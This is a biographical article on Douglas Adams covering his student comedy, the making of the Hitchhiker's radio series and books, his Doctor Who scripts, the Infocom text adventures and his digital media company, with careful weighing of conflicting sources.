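# Douglas Adams: comedy writer, software maker and speaker on technology

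## Learning to write comedy: Cambridge, Footlights and Monty Python, 1971–1977

Douglas Adams (1952–2001) was an English writer, best known for *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* (*Hitchhiker's* for short), a science-fiction comedy that BBC radio first broadcast in 1978. He later turned it into novels, a television series and a computer game. He started by writing comedy sketches for student shows and other people's programmes, then wrote radio, television and books of his own. From the 1980s he also made software, and in the 1990s he became a popular lecturer and broadcaster on computers and the Internet. His sketch writing went badly, and by the end of 1976, five years after he arrived at Cambridge University hoping to learn the craft, he was 24, in debt and living with his family.

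Footlights, the Cambridge University student comedy club, was a known way into professional comedy. It had trained several members of Monty Python, the team whose BBC television series *Monty Python's Flying Circus* began in 1969. In the summer the club staged a revue (a stage show of short comic sketches and songs), and a successful one could go on to Oxford or a London theatre. Professional comedians went to student shows, and two of the Pythons came across Adams's work that way. After graduating, a student could look for a staff job at the BBC or try to live as a freelancer. BBC radio comedy shows bought individual sketches, and a writer whose sketches were well received could hope to be commissioned to write something longer.

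Adams decided on a career in comedy while at school. He told Fleming (1981), in the *Starburst* magazine interview *Don't Panic*, that he saw John Cleese, later of Monty Python, on the BBC's *The Frost Report* and decided he could do the same because he was just as tall. He wanted to perform his own material, as the Pythons would. He already found writing the harder part. At school he would worry over a script, tear up the paper and produce nothing. An essay on religious poetry that brought in the Beatles and William Blake won him an exhibition (a scholarship) to read English at St John's College, Cambridge, where he started in 1971.

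### Getting into Footlights

Adams and Footlights did not take to each other at once. *Douglas Adams* (2010), a biography on h2g2, the website he later helped to create, quotes him calling the club's members "aloof and rather pleased with themselves". He spent his first term in the Cambridge University Light Entertainment Society instead. According to the same biography, Footlights would buy sketches from him but would not let him perform.

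Simon Jones, an older student whom Adams found much friendlier than the rest, got him into Footlights. Decades later, Jones recalled the audition for CAM, the Cambridge alumni magazine. Adams pretended to be a human water pump, while other undergraduates made intellectual jokes about Dante or Kant. Jones and his colleagues thought a man willing to make a fool of himself would be useful on stage, and the club elected him in February 1972.

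Douglas Adams was bold with people who could help him. In November 1972 he interviewed Cleese for *Varsity*, the student newspaper. Will Adams, a fellow student and no relation, told CAM that Douglas also introduced himself to Cleese at an underground station. According to Will, Cleese eventually invited the young writers to his flat and went through their material as a tutor goes through an essay. It is not clear which meeting came first.

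In his first weeks at Cambridge, Geoffrey McGivern noticed Adams at the Cambridge Union, the university debating society. Everyone was in black tie when Adams, who was very tall, walked in wearing pyjamas and eating a bowl of cereal. He then gave a hilarious speech. The St John's College catalogue *Papers of Douglas Noël Adams* lists a fragment of a Union speech that opens "Walk in late with a bowl of cereal in my hand", so Adams had apparently scripted the entrance.

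Adams liked to claim that he wrote only three essays in his three years at Cambridge. Adam Crothers, who works with Adams's papers at St John's, told CAM that this was a myth and that Adams took his studies seriously. Adams left in 1974 with a lower second.

### Adams-Smith-Adams

Adams first wrote with his room-mate, Keith Jeffery, and they worked together until November 1972. His lasting partners were Will Adams and Martin Smith. Smith had joined Footlights in the same spring as Douglas and introduced the two Adamses to each other. The three wrote 50 to 70 sketches a year as Adams-Smith-Adams. Smith told CAM that Douglas would come bounding up with one very funny paragraph, which he was proud of, and the other two would work it into a sketch of two or three minutes. Douglas would then cut it back to thirty seconds, and the process would start again.

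Will Adams said more bluntly that Douglas had the surreal ideas and needed "journeyman scriptwriters" to give them a beginning, a middle and a punchline. Both men were describing their own share of the credit, which may have biased their account, but it fits what happened later when Douglas wrote without them.

They were proudest of a sketch about the Crawley and District Paranoid Society. Smith remembered Graham Chapman of Monty Python shouting in a pub, after a revue, that he wished he had written it. Terry Jones, another Python, thought Adams was performing this sketch the first time he saw him. He told the biographer Simpson (2016) that the sketch was funnier than Adams's performance. Mary Allen, who joined the group for a revue in 1974, said Adams found it very difficult to perform without laughing.

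The trio hired a theatre for a week and staged their own revues, including *Several Poor Players Strutting and Fretting* and *The Patter of Tiny Minds*. The 1974 Footlights revue, *Chox*, drew heavily on Adams-Smith-Adams material, but the people casting it left Douglas out because they thought he was not a strong enough performer.

The run Adams missed began with two weeks at the Cambridge Arts Theatre from 3 June, followed by a week at the Oxford Playhouse and four weeks at the Comedy Theatre in London from 15 July, according to the programmes and flyer in *Items relating to the 1974 Cambridge Footlights Revue, Chox*, at St John's College, Cambridge. Cambridge University Library's *Photographs of members of the cast of 'Chox'* (2004) show nine performers, including McGivern, Griff Rhys Jones and Clive Anderson. Adams's papers at St John's also include an 82-page *Television script for Cambridge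 Footlights Revue 1974*.

Adams thought the way Footlights now worked had kept a talented generation from forming a group of its own. In the years that produced Python, he told Fleming in *Don't Panic II*, the writer-performers ran things, and a producer came in afterwards to help them get their show on to the screen. By his own time Footlights had become "a producer's show". One person, often someone who had graduated two years earlier and come back for the job, decided what the revue would be and chose the writers and the cast separately.

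Adams clearly had a personal stake in the argument, and his friends' memories of his acting suggest that the casting decision was sound. He later conceded that the world was "probably quite rightly" unenthusiastic about him as a performer, though lecturing eventually gave him the stage he wanted. Still, he had a point about the system. It allowed *Chox* to use his sketches without casting him, which would have been much harder in a club run by its writer-performers. In 1976, two years after graduating, Adams himself became the returning graduate, directing that summer's Footlights revue, *A Kick in the Stalls*.

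### Working with Graham Chapman

Cleese left the Python television series early in 1974, and Chapman, his writing partner, needed someone else to write with. Chapman met Adams in July, at the party for the London opening of *Chox*. Adams's own account, in the newspaper profile *Planet of the japes* (Wroe, 2000), is that Chapman liked some of his sketches and contacted him. When Adams went to see him, Chapman asked for help with a script that he had to finish that afternoon. According to the h2g2 biography, *A Kick in the Stalls* brought Adams to Chapman's attention, but this cannot be right because that revue dates from 1976 and Adams appeared on screen in Python in November 1974.

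Chapman brought Adams along to rehearsals and read-throughs for the fourth and last Python series. Adams was 22 and had gone to Cambridge in order to become a Python, so this must have felt like success. But very little of his work reached the screen. He received a writing credit for one sketch, "Patient Abuse", and appeared briefly twice, first as a surgeon in a mask and then in women's clothes, loading a missile on to a cart. He also contributed to a sketch about Marilyn Monroe on the 1975 album that accompanied the film *Monty Python and the Holy Grail*. The television credit sounds grander than it was because the only other outsider to get one was the musician Neil Innes. Adams put his share at "about half a dozen lines" across Python and called his contributions "hardly worth mentioning".

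Outside Python, the two men wrote a good deal of unsuccessful material. In 1974 they wrote a science-fiction comedy script for Ringo Starr, the former Beatles drummer, but all the major American networks rejected it. Time magazine later said it was unsure whether the show would have been good or bad.

They got further with *Out of the Trees*, a sketch series they wrote with Bernard McKenna. The BBC made a pilot, with Chapman in the lead and Simon Jones and Mark Wing-Davey in support, and showed it once in 1976, late on a Saturday night, at the same time as the football programme *Match of the Day*. Adams doubted that anyone had reviewed it. In one storyline, a man picks a flower and the police complain. The fire brigade turns up, then the army, and eventually the world blows up.

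Adams told Fleming that the pilot had some very good material in it but "just didn't hang together properly", because the writers had never really found a structure. Will Adams had seen the same weakness in Douglas at Cambridge. Chapman was not the person to correct it because, unlike the two partners Adams had lost, who supplied order, he mostly supplied surprises, as Adams himself did. Adams admired Chapman enormously. He told Wroe that Chapman's strength was to fling something into the mix that turned it all upside down, and that he needed other people's discipline for his brilliance to work. Chapman was also drinking a couple of bottles of gin a day at the time.

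Adams and Chapman had their worst quarrel over Chapman's autobiography. Adams was the first of about five co-authors and came to think that two people could not write such a book together. They "virtually came to blows". When *A Liar's Autobiography* finally came out, Adams thought it was good except for the section he had worked on, which he thought was very bad.

Accounts of the end of Adams's partnership with Chapman vary. Adams told Fleming in 1981 that *Out of the Trees* never became a series because Chapman was drawn back into Monty Python. According to biographical accounts, Adams ended the collaboration because Chapman's drinking made him so difficult to work with. Both may be true, since the first explains only why the series wasn't made. Adams also gave different lengths for the partnership, telling Fleming it lasted eighteen months and Wroe about a year. Their last joint script,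 an episode of the television sitcom *Doctor on the Go*, was broadcast in February 1977, after they had parted.

### Work that nobody would buy

Adams also tried to sell material without Chapman. The BBC took an occasional piece, but his writing did not suit the radio and television comedy of the day, and he was unwilling or unable to adapt it. The sketch form itself was part of the problem. Mary Allen, who had performed his sketches at Cambridge, told Wroe that "you had to suit it and it had to suit you", and that he created a weird world even in a short piece. She thought a longer narrative suited him much better. Radio sketch shows had their own style and only a few minutes for each item, which left little room for a writer who needed to build a world first.

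Simon Brett, the producer of the Radio 4 comedy *The Burkiss Way*, asked Adams for some material when Adams had decided that he could no longer write. Brett insisted, so Adams wrote a sketch meant to prove that he was finished as a writer, but people liked it. The sketch was broadcast early in 1977 and was his first professional work as a solo writer.

Adams also had difficulty selling science-fiction comedy, the subject he cared about most. He told Fleming that he had spent every summer since Cambridge trying to interest people in it, without success. He sent at least two story outlines to the production office of *Doctor Who*, the BBC's long-running series about a traveller in time and space. The 1974 outline concerned a spaceship full of useless passengers fleeing a catastrophe. The office turned it down as too close to *The Ark in Space*, a *Doctor Who* story broadcast in 1975. In 1976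 he tried again with *Doctor Who and the Krikkitmen*, which the producer Graham Williams rejected as "too silly". Adams later used both ideas in *Hitchhiker's*.

He had a willing collaborator in John Lloyd, a Cambridge friend who had become a BBC radio producer and for a time shared a flat with him. Lloyd told Tate, in *John Lloyd's comedy A to J*, that when Lloyd got home from work, Adams would leap out of the bath and want to start on a film or a sitcom. They developed several projects, including a film based on the *Guinness Book of Records*, in which aliens competed against humans at an intergalactic sporting event. It collapsed because there was supposedly no market for science-fiction films. Another was *Sno 7 and the White Dwarfs*, a radio sitcom about two astrophysicists trapped in an observatory on Mount Everest. The BBC responded that science fiction was "too 1950s". *Star Wars*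 changed that view in 1977, but until then no one was commissioning the kind of work Adams specialised in.

Adams's work picked up briefly in the summer of 1976, when he directed the Footlights revue and also wrote and performed a show at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe with Lloyd, David Renwick and Andrew Marshall. Then it dried up again. He had "a large overdraft" from his time with Chapman, he struggled to pay his rent of £17 a week, and panic about money stopped him writing. He answered a newspaper advertisement and became a bodyguard to a rich Arab family (an oil family in the 1981 interview, the rulers of Qatar in Wroe), sitting outside hotel bedrooms through the night. Wroe also dates his job cleaning chicken sheds to these years, though Fleming and h2g2 both say he did it as a student. In a 1979 interview, later published by Darker Matter, Adams recalled thinking at the time, "Here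 I am, aged 24, and I'm totally washed up."

At Christmas 1976 he went to see his mother in Stalbridge, Dorset, and stayed for about a year. He still sent the odd sketch to radio shows, but he thought about giving up writing and moving to Hong Kong. St John's College describes the connections he made in student comedy as "integral to his future work", and three people he knew from Cambridge worked on the 1978 radio series. John Lloyd helped him write the last two episodes, Simon Jones played the hero, Arthur Dent, and Geoffrey McGivern played Arthur's alien friend, Ford Prefect.

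## Writing for radio, television and print: Hitchhiker's, Doctor Who and Dirk Gently

In February 1977 Simon Brett, the producer of *The Burkiss Way*, asked Adams to pitch a sitcom. Adams first suggested one about people living in bedsits, since most sitcoms seemed to be about that. Brett suggested a science-fiction comedy instead, which Adams had "been fighting for all these years". The BBC's drama and comedy departments had each referred him to the other, drama because his idea had jokes and comedy because it had robots and spaceships.

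Adams's first idea was *The Ends of the Earth*, six separate stories that each ended with the destruction of the Earth. In the first, aliens demolish the planet to make way for a hyperspace route on the same day that the council comes to knock down Arthur Dent's house for a bypass. Adams then realized that he needed a character who knew what was about to happen. This had to be an alien with a reason to be on Earth, so he created Ford Prefect, a researcher for a travel guide. The guide could explain anything in the universe to the listener, and Adams found it so useful that he dropped the other five stories and continued Arthur and Ford's story in space.

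Adams already had a title. In his usual account, he thought of it in 1971 while lying drunk in a field in Innsbruck with a copy of the *Hitch-hiker's Guide to Europe*. Several Cambridge friends remembered him having the idea in Greece in 1973. Adams said that constant retelling had "completely obliterated my memory of the actual event".

The BBC commissioned a pilot on 1 March 1977. Adams delivered the script on 4 April and Brett recorded it on 28 June, with Simon Jones and Geoffrey McGivern in the parts Adams had written for them. Everyone who could approve a series then went on holiday. Adams, who badly needed money, said in an interview quoted by Time that while he waited he sent the pilot script to Robert Holmes, the script editor of *Doctor Who*, who asked him to come in. In another account, Richard Imison, a BBC radio colleague, sent the script, and Holmes's successor, Anthony Read,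 asked for a story. Read replaced Holmes that year, so Adams may have dealt with both.

The BBC approved *Hitchhiker's* on 31 August and commissioned the other five episodes on 1 September. GamesRadar puts the fee at £180 a script. On 20 October the BBC also commissioned a *Doctor Who* serial from Adams. He had hardly been able to sell a sketch a year earlier and now had to write for both series at once.

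### Six episodes without a plan

Adams wrote *Hitchhiker's* one episode at a time, without an overall plot. He would leave his heroes in a hopeless position and work out their escape when he wrote the next script. Early in the series the Vogons, the bureaucratic aliens who destroyed the Earth, throw Arthur and Ford out of an airlock, and a passing ship picks them up 29 seconds later. The coincidence would be feeble in most stories, but Adams made it part of the joke by giving the ship an Infinite Improbability Drive, which makes wildly unlikely things happen. At the end of the fourth episode the heroes are sheltering behind a computer bank while the police shoot at it. By the fifth, the computer has exploded and blown them forward in time to a restaurant where the guests watch the universe end.

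This way of working suited Adams, who had never been good at structure, but it was slow, and he also had *Doctor Who* scripts to write. He asked his old friend John Lloyd to write the last two episodes with him. Lloyd contributed ideas from *GiGax*, his unfinished novel, and Adams reused his idea of a spaceship full of useless passengers, which had been rejected for *Doctor Who* in 1974. Lloyd thought time was only part of the problem. He told Tate that Adams hated writing and the loneliness of it, and pointed out that pairs of writers had produced many of the great comedies.

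Writing without a plan also caused Adams trouble later. The sixth episode ends with Arthur and Ford stranded on prehistoric Earth after a monster has eaten everyone else, and when the BBC wanted more, Adams had to find a way to continue the story from there. He therefore left the end of the second series open so that a third could start quickly, but he never wrote one.

### The machines

Jimmy Maher, a historian of computer games, quotes Adams as saying that he was writing about "precisely here and now" on an epic scale. The machines in *Hitchhiker's* are mostly jokes about people and the things they buy. The Guide, an electronic handheld book, gives a detailed cocktail recipe but dismisses the Earth as "mostly harmless", a joke about the odd priorities of people who compile reference books. The makers of Deep Thought, a vast computer, ask it for the answer to "life, the universe and everything".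 After seven and a half million years it produces 42, and they realise that they never knew the question. The joke is about people who want a final answer before they have worked out what they are asking. A bigger computer, the Earth, is five minutes from finding the question when the Vogons demolish it. The doors, lifts and robots have "genuine people personalities", which the manufacturer advertises but nobody on board seems to want. The unbearably cheerful doors and the lifts with existential worries mock companies that add features without asking whether they improve the product. Marvin, an enormously intelligent robot produced by the same programme, is depressed, and the joke is that a machine with a really human personality might be as miserable as a human. Adams admitted that he could be embarrassingly like Marvin himself.

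### Making it sound like a record

Brett left the BBC after the pilot, and Geoffrey Perkins produced the other five episodes. Perkins had first seen Adams in 1976, making a speech on a rickety chair while the cast of his Footlights revue heckled him. He thought Adams would carry on in the face of adversity and would soon fall off the chair, and said he was right about both. Perkins's recollections, which The Register's *Grab a towel and pour yourself a Pan Galactic Gargle Blaster* (2020) takes from the published scripts, give an idea of how the two men worked.

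Adams wanted the show to sound "like a rock album", with voices, effects and music so closely combined that the listener would believe in another world. Radio comedy normally had a studio audience, and some people at the BBC wanted one here. An audience would have been bored, because an episode took about a week to make, the cast recorded scenes out of order, and sometimes fewer than half the actors in a scene were on stage together. The others sat in cubicles so that the engineers could treat their voices separately. Mark Wing-Davey, who played Zaphod Beeblebrox, the President of the Galaxy, called it "cupboard acting". The crew occasionally forgot an actor in a cubicle, who would eventually ask to come out.

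The BBC Radiophonic Workshop, the corporation's electronic sound studio, made most of the effects by altering recordings from ordinary BBC sound-effects discs and used a synthesiser for much of the rest. The team had one eight-track tape recorder, which had too few tracks for all the layers Adams wanted. For continuous sounds, such as Marvin's walk, they joined a length of tape into a loop and let it run. Three or four loops went round the room at a time while the team mixed the other sounds live. Perkins thought it looked as if someone had put up "grim black Christmas decorations". Writers did not usually attend this stage, but Adams was there for much of it. "It was hard to stay sane doing that," he said of the time they could spend on a single two-second effect, according to tn2 Magazine.

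*Hitchhiker's* was the first BBC radio comedy series made in stereo. It is often called the first radio comedy in stereo, including by tn2 Magazine, but some comedy had been broadcast in stereo before it. The BBC began stereo experiments in 1958, and Audioboom's *Stereophony* describes Saturday-morning test programmes in which listeners took the left channel from a radio and the right from a television set. Most of these broadcasts were music, but a few contained comedy. When *Hitchhiker's* was made, the BBC allowed stereo only for drama, so it briefly listed the show as a drama. Adams said that stereo was impossible for comedy before *Hitchhiker's* and compulsory afterwards.

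Radio 4 broadcast the first episode at 10.30pm on Wednesday 8 March 1978, five days after the team had finished the last one. The late hour disappointed Adams, but the show had little competition then, and listeners told their friends. So many people asked to hear the episodes they had missed that the BBC began repeating the series on 23 April, less than two weeks after it ended. Fans wrote to Megadodo Publications, the Guide's fictional publisher, and the Post Office delivered the letters to the production office. A critic on Radio 3 compared the show's effect with that of Monty Python. According to SF Encyclopedia, Hitchhiker's is the only radio show ever nominated for a Hugo, a major science-fiction award.

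### Doctor Who

Success on the radio did not make Adams rich. In May 1978 he took a job as a BBC radio producer "for the money" and worked on *Week Ending* and *The News Quiz*. That autumn *Doctor Who* broadcast his serial *The Pirate Planet*, about a hollow planet that materialises around smaller ones and strips them of their minerals. In October he replaced Read as script editor, a job that involved commissioning scripts and rewriting them until they could be filmed. Darker Matter describes him as hard up and fairly happy to grab the job.

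For the 1979–80 season, Adams rewrote almost all of Terry Nation's script for *Destiny of the Daleks*, without a credit, because it was too expensive to film. For *City of Death*, he and the producer Graham Williams wrote a new script from a storyline by David Fisher, under the name David Agnew. An alien in Paris plans to steal the *Mona Lisa*, having commissioned it from Leonardo five centuries earlier in another incarnation. SF Encyclopedia's *Adams, Douglas* singles out the story as "inventive and witty", and in 2008 the *Daily Telegraph* named it one of the ten greatest *Doctor Who* stories.

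Adams wrote the last serial of the season, *Shada*, himself. A strike at the BBC stopped filming partway through, and the BBC never broadcast the story. Fans came to think of it as a lost classic, but Adams called his script a "patchwork" and said nobody would have been so interested if the BBC had finished it. The BBC released the surviving footage on video in 1992, apparently because Adams had signed the permission by accident. He kept his name off it and gave his fee to the charity Comic Relief.

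In 1979 Adams was supposed to be editing *Doctor Who* while writing a *Hitchhiker's* novel, a stage adaptation, a version for records and a second radio series. The radio series suffered most. The cast could not complete the first day's recording on 19 May because he had not finished the script, and Perkins cancelled two more sessions that summer. Radio 4 had scheduled the five new episodes for consecutive nights in January 1980. The team finished mixing the last episode on the day of the broadcast, and the tape arrived a few minutes before it was due on air. Adams had left *Doctor Who* by then.

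### From radio to books

Pan Books bought the rights to a *Hitchhiker's* novel in August 1978. Adams arranged to write it with Lloyd, then told him that he would write it alone. Lloyd was in debt and had been counting on the money. He was appalled when his new agent advised him to demand ten per cent of anything with the word *Hitchhiker* on it, and he settled for half of the £3,000 advance. Adams later said that he had been "perfectly within" his rights but should have handled it better. Lloyd made his name as a television producer instead, with *Not the Nine O'Clock News* and *Blackadder*. In Sci-Fi Bulletin's *Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, he says that he would "never have done anything" if Adams had not sacked him. He also says that he bears no grudge, but that there are lines people shouldn't cross.

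The novel, published in October 1979, covers only the first four of the six radio episodes. At the time, Adams said he did not want to use anything he had written with Lloyd. In later years he said the reason was that he was running late. He certainly was, but the earlier explanation fits better, because the book stops just where Lloyd's contribution begins and later versions of the story leave out most of Lloyd's material.

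The book sold 250,000 copies in three months and reached a million faster than any previous Pan title. The American rights to it and its sequel sold for $2.3 million. Adams compared the experience to being "helicoptered to the top of Mount Everest". By the time he died in 2001, the *Hitchhiker's* books had sold 14 million copies, or 15 million by some counts.

Adams wrote four more Hitchhiker's novels. *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* (1980) rearranges material from both radio series. *Life, the Universe and Everything* (1982) sends Arthur to stop a race of xenophobes whose war gave rise to the game of cricket. In *So Long, and Thanks for All the Fish* (1984), Arthur falls in love after returning to an Earth that has mysteriously reappeared. In *Mostly Harmless* (1992), he has a daughter, and the Earth is destroyed again.

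The cricket book shows how reluctant Adams was to waste an idea. It began as *Doctor Who and the Krikkitmen*, the outline that Williams rejected in 1976. Adams and Tom Baker, who played the Doctor, then tried for at least two years to sell it as a film. It was also the likely plot for a second television series of *Hitchhiker's*, and when that series fell through, Adams removed the Doctor and turned the story into a novel.

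### Stage, television and film

Ken Campbell directed the first stage version of Hitchhiker's at the Institute of Contemporary Arts in London in May 1979, and Theatr Clwyd toured another around Wales the following winter. In July 1980 Campbell's production moved to the Rainbow, a large London rock venue, and lost money. Adams called it "a fiasco" and blamed the size of the venue and the overdone effects.

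BBC2 showed the six-part television series in January and February 1981, with most of the radio cast. Adams found it clunky and quarrelled with the producer, Alan J. W. Bell. Accounts attribute the lack of a second series variously to the budget, the scripts and Bell. Television also lacked an advantage of radio, where a spaceship cost no more than a bedsit because listeners imagined the sets.

The *Hitchhiker's* film took the longest to make. Ivan Reitman was going to produce it in 1982 but left after creative disagreements with Adams, who complained that one Hollywood team wanted "*Star Wars* with jokes". For almost two decades Adams held out for a large budget and control over the script, which studios rarely give the same writer. He reached a deal with Disney in 1997 and moved his family to California in 1999, when production seemed close. A year later he compared Hollywood to grilling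 a steak by having a succession of people come in and breathe on it. The film came out in April 2005, four years after his death, and he shares the screenplay credit with Karey Kirkpatrick.

### Deadlines and critics

Adams was famous for missing deadlines. The best-known joke about this, that he loved the whooshing noise deadlines made as they went by, has no traceable source. In 1984, a few weeks before *So Long, and Thanks for All the Fish* was due, he had written 25 pages. Sonny Mehta, Pan's editorial director, shut himself in a hotel suite with Adams and kept an eye on him until he finished. The book was probably harder to write because it was Adams's first novel without a script or story outline to work from.

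Critics have complained that Adams's endings are abrupt and his plots thin. Maher, who admires him, more or less agrees: "No one reads *Hitchhiker's* for the plot anyway." He reads Adams for the sentences, such as the one about spaceships that "hung in the sky in much the same way that bricks don't". Other defenders say that Adams disrupted his plots on purpose, since a tidy ending would not suit a meaningless universe. This explains the joke about 42, but it is harder to believe of a book that he completed under guard in a hotel. Adams also thought that humour should underpin a story and not undermine it.

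Adams's female characters are weaker. Trillian, the only important woman in the first radio series, is missing from the second, where the audience learns that she has been forced to marry the head of a branch of the Galactic Rotary Club. Adams said that he found women "completely mysterious" and was always nervous of writing one badly. His official biographer, Nick Webb, accepted that the early female characters were mainly foils for the men, but thought that Adams had improved by the time he wrote Kate Schechter in the Dirk Gently books.

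### Dirk Gently and Last Chance to See

By the mid-1980s Adams felt trapped by *Hitchhiker's*, which he had meant to end after two novels. *Dirk Gently's Holistic Detective Agency* (1987) let him start again on Earth with a detective who believes everything is connected. Adams took some of the plot from his *Doctor Who* scripts. The elderly Cambridge professor with a time machine in his college rooms comes from *Shada*, and the alien who wants to undo the explosion that began life on Earth comes from *City of Death*.

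Writing a detective story made Adams build a plot. Arthur Dent's universe is funny because things happen in it for no good reason, so in *Hitchhiker's* Adams could always get out of trouble with another absurdity. In a mystery, the absurdities have to turn out to be clues. SF Encyclopedia says the result "may be his most satisfying and complex novel". The detective story also let him write about human actions with distant consequences, including pollution and extinction, whereas humanity barely matters in *Hitchhiker's*. The book and its sequel, *The Long Dark Tea-Time of the Soul* (1988), never became as popular as *Hitchhiker's*, and Maher sees *Mostly Harmless* partly as Adams's revenge on the fans who had wanted more of the same.

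Adams was thinking about extinction because of a magazine assignment. In 1985 the World Wildlife Fund and the *Observer* sent him to Madagascar with the zoologist Mark Carwardine to look for the aye-aye, a rare nocturnal lemur. He enjoyed the trip enormously and found it profound. In 1988 the two men travelled the world to find other endangered animals, including the kakapo, a flightless parrot from New Zealand, and the baiji, a dolphin of the Yangtze river. A BBC radio series followed in 1989 and a book, *Last Chance to See*, in 1990.

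Adams was prouder of this book than of any other, and its modest sales disappointed him. He cared about the subject and campaigned for endangered species for the rest of his life. The work may also have suited him better than fiction, because his companion knew the facts and the journeys gave him a story, so he did not have to invent one alone.

Adams never finished a novel after *Mostly Harmless*. He spent years on a third Dirk Gently book, *The Salmon of Doubt*, then began to wonder whether its ideas belonged in a sixth *Hitchhiker's* book. He thought *Mostly Harmless* was "a bleak book" and wanted to end the series more cheerfully. About 100 pages of the unfinished novel came out in 2002, the year after he died.

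## Making software: the Macintosh, computer games, The Digital Village and h2g2

Adams had built a career partly on jokes about computers before he owned one, and he did not like them at first, according to 50 Years of Text Games' *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. He bought a word processor in 1982 and soon replaced it with a DEC Rainbow computer, followed by several others, including an Apricot and a BBC Micro. Maher (2013), in *The Computerized Hitchhiker's*, sees this as a natural step for a man who had already filled his home with cameras and guitars. Adams also began playing text adventures, games in which the player types commands and reads the replies, and found that they helped him avoid writing.

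In February 1984 Adams visited Infocom, the company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that made the text adventures he liked best. The staff showed him a loft full of computers, including a pre-release Apple Macintosh. He promptly bought a Macintosh to take home. He had three by 1985 and six by 1987, and eventually needed a room for the obsolete ones. Apple later made him an "AppleMaster", one of a group of well-known users who promoted its products.

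Adams always claimed that his was the first Macintosh in Britain. In a stronger version of the story, he was the first person in Europe to buy one and his friend Stephen Fry, the actor, was the second. Fry has described queuing just behind Adams in a London shop on 24 January 1984, the day Apple launched the machine. But if Adams saw his first Macintosh in February, when he visited Infocom in Massachusetts, he can't have been queuing for one in London the month before. Maher thinks the claim about Britain is quite possibly right, but it would be hard to prove.

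### The Hitchhiker's game

The first *Hitchhiker's* game was made without Adams's involvement. In 1981 a civil servant named Bob Chappell asked Pan Books if he could base a text adventure on the novel, and Pan agreed without really understanding what he meant. By 1983 other companies were selling unauthorized versions, and Adams's side forced Chappell's publisher to remove every reference to *Hitchhiker's* from the game. Adams's advisers were saving the official game for the release of the film. When the film stalled that autumn, his agent, Ed Victor, negotiated a contract with Infocom for six games.

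A text adventure depends on its parser, the part of the program that interprets what the player types. Maher, in *Bureaucracy*, gives an example from Adams's second game, in which the player types "put unlabelled cartridge in computer". An Infocom parser splits the line into words and looks each one up in the game's vocabulary. It identifies a verb, two objects and the preposition that connects them, and uses the adjective to decide which cartridge the player means. The game then checks its rules about what is possible. Another cartridge is already in the computer, so the game replies that the player would have to take that one out. If the player types "blank" instead of "unlabelled", the parser rejects the word before the game checks its rules.

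Infocom paired Adams with Steve Meretzky, a designer whose first game, *Planetfall*, had reminded its testers of *Hitchhiker's*, though Meretzky had never heard of it. In the BBC's *Interview with Steve Meretzky, co-author of the Game*, he told Simpson that they would design the game together, Adams would write the most important passages, and Meretzky would write the rest and do the programming. After a week together in February, they emailed each other every day, which was unusual in 1984.

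Adams fell behind almost immediately. By May half the game was still undesigned, and Victor had sent Adams to Huntsham Court, a country hotel in Devon, where he was failing to write *So Long, and Thanks for All the Fish*. Infocom sent Meretzky to join him, with orders not to leave until the design was finished. They finished it in four days, coming up with the last puzzle on a beach at Exmoor, where they had driven because they were stuck. Meretzky went home and programmed the whole game in about three weeks, and it came out in October.

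Maher reckons that Meretzky did at least 90 per cent of the work. Adams mostly wrote the replies to correct commands, and most of what a player types is wrong. But shortly before the release Adams said he often couldn't tell which of them had written what, and Meretzky says he would never have thought of the game's strangest ideas himself. The player starts with a splitting headache and an object called "no tea". At one point the game is written to give the player false information. At another, words that the player typed and the parser couldn't interpret fall through a wormhole and start an interstellar war. For this joke, the program had to store the player's exact words and print them several turns later. Infocom's system could not do this, so the company's more expert programmers had to change the underlying code.

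The most famous puzzle concerns the Babel fish, a creature that translates any language when it is in the listener's ear. A machine dispenses the fish, which shoots across the room and disappears. Each time the player blocks its escape route, it escapes by another. Infocom's testers wanted to drop the puzzle because it was too hard. When Meretzky asked Adams what to tell them, Adams said, "Tell them to f*** off!" Infocom later sold T-shirts to people who had solved the puzzle.

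Meretzky puts the game's sales at about 400,000 and Maher at almost 300,000. It was Infocom's second most successful game, after *Zork I*.

### Bureaucracy

Infocom wanted a sequel every year, but Adams was sick of *Hitchhiker's*. He wanted to make a game about his bank, which, he said, kept sending letters to his old address for two years, including one apologising for the mistake. In the game, *Bureaucracy*, the parser would be one of the bureaucrats, and each quarrel with it would raise the player's blood pressure. Maher thinks this idea was brilliant, since a parser already rejects a command over one word, as a petty official rejects a form.

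Adams did very little work on *Bureaucracy*. Infocom assigned one designer or programmer after another, and several travelled to meet him, but after almost two years he had supplied only the title, the blood-pressure monitor and a few vague puzzles. In January 1986 he spent several days helping a rival company, Lucasfilm Games, with its adventure game *Labyrinth*. Late that year his friend Michael Bywater, a humorist and columnist, flew to Boston and rewrote almost every word of *Bureaucracy* in about three weeks. According to the MetaFilter post *You wrote a game with Douglas* (2010), Bywater and Meretzky later compared notes, and the post's title comes from the remark that one of them had written a game with Adams and the other "instead of Douglas". Adams's name went on the box, though Maher says that when Adams promoted the game on television, he plainly had only a vague idea of what happened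 in it.

*Bureaucracy* came out in March 1987 and sold about 40,000 copies, according to Simpson, or not quite 30,000, according to Maher. By either figure, it sold about a tenth as many as *Hitchhiker's*. The missing *Hitchhiker's* name must have hurt sales, as Infocom had feared, and the game had passed through too many hands to be coherent. The market had also shrunk. Even 30,000 copies was slightly above Infocom's average by then, and the company closed in 1989.

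### The Digital Village

Adams got back into software through Robbie Stamp and Richard Creasey, two television executives who had worked at Central Television. *The Frankie Roberto Interview* (Roberto, 2004) reports that Creasey and Adams had discussed the future of television at a festival in Edinburgh and talked about a medium in which the audience could make things as well as watch them. When Stamp described his plans for a digital media company, Adams asked how much a stake would cost. Adams said "I'm in" after Stamp, who says he hadn't been looking for money, named a figure on the spot.

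Sources give various dates for the founding of The Digital Village, from 1992 onwards. Foley (2001), in *Hitch-hiker's Guide to the Galaxy comes true*, says 1994, while Maher, in *The Later Years of Douglas Adams*, says that Adams joined late in 1995. The later date fits better with the start of the company's first big project in May 1996.

Adams called himself the company's Chief Fantasist. He insisted that it was a "multiple media" company, not a multimedia one, meaning it would work in television, film and radio as well as on CD-ROM and the Internet. He told Salon's *Starship trouper* that novelists don't normally have a staff to make these things, and that each medium could bring an audience to the others. His evidence was a BBC radio reading from his book about endangered animals. The company put up a small website to accompany it, and an hour after the announcer gave the address, the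 site had received 20,000 hits.

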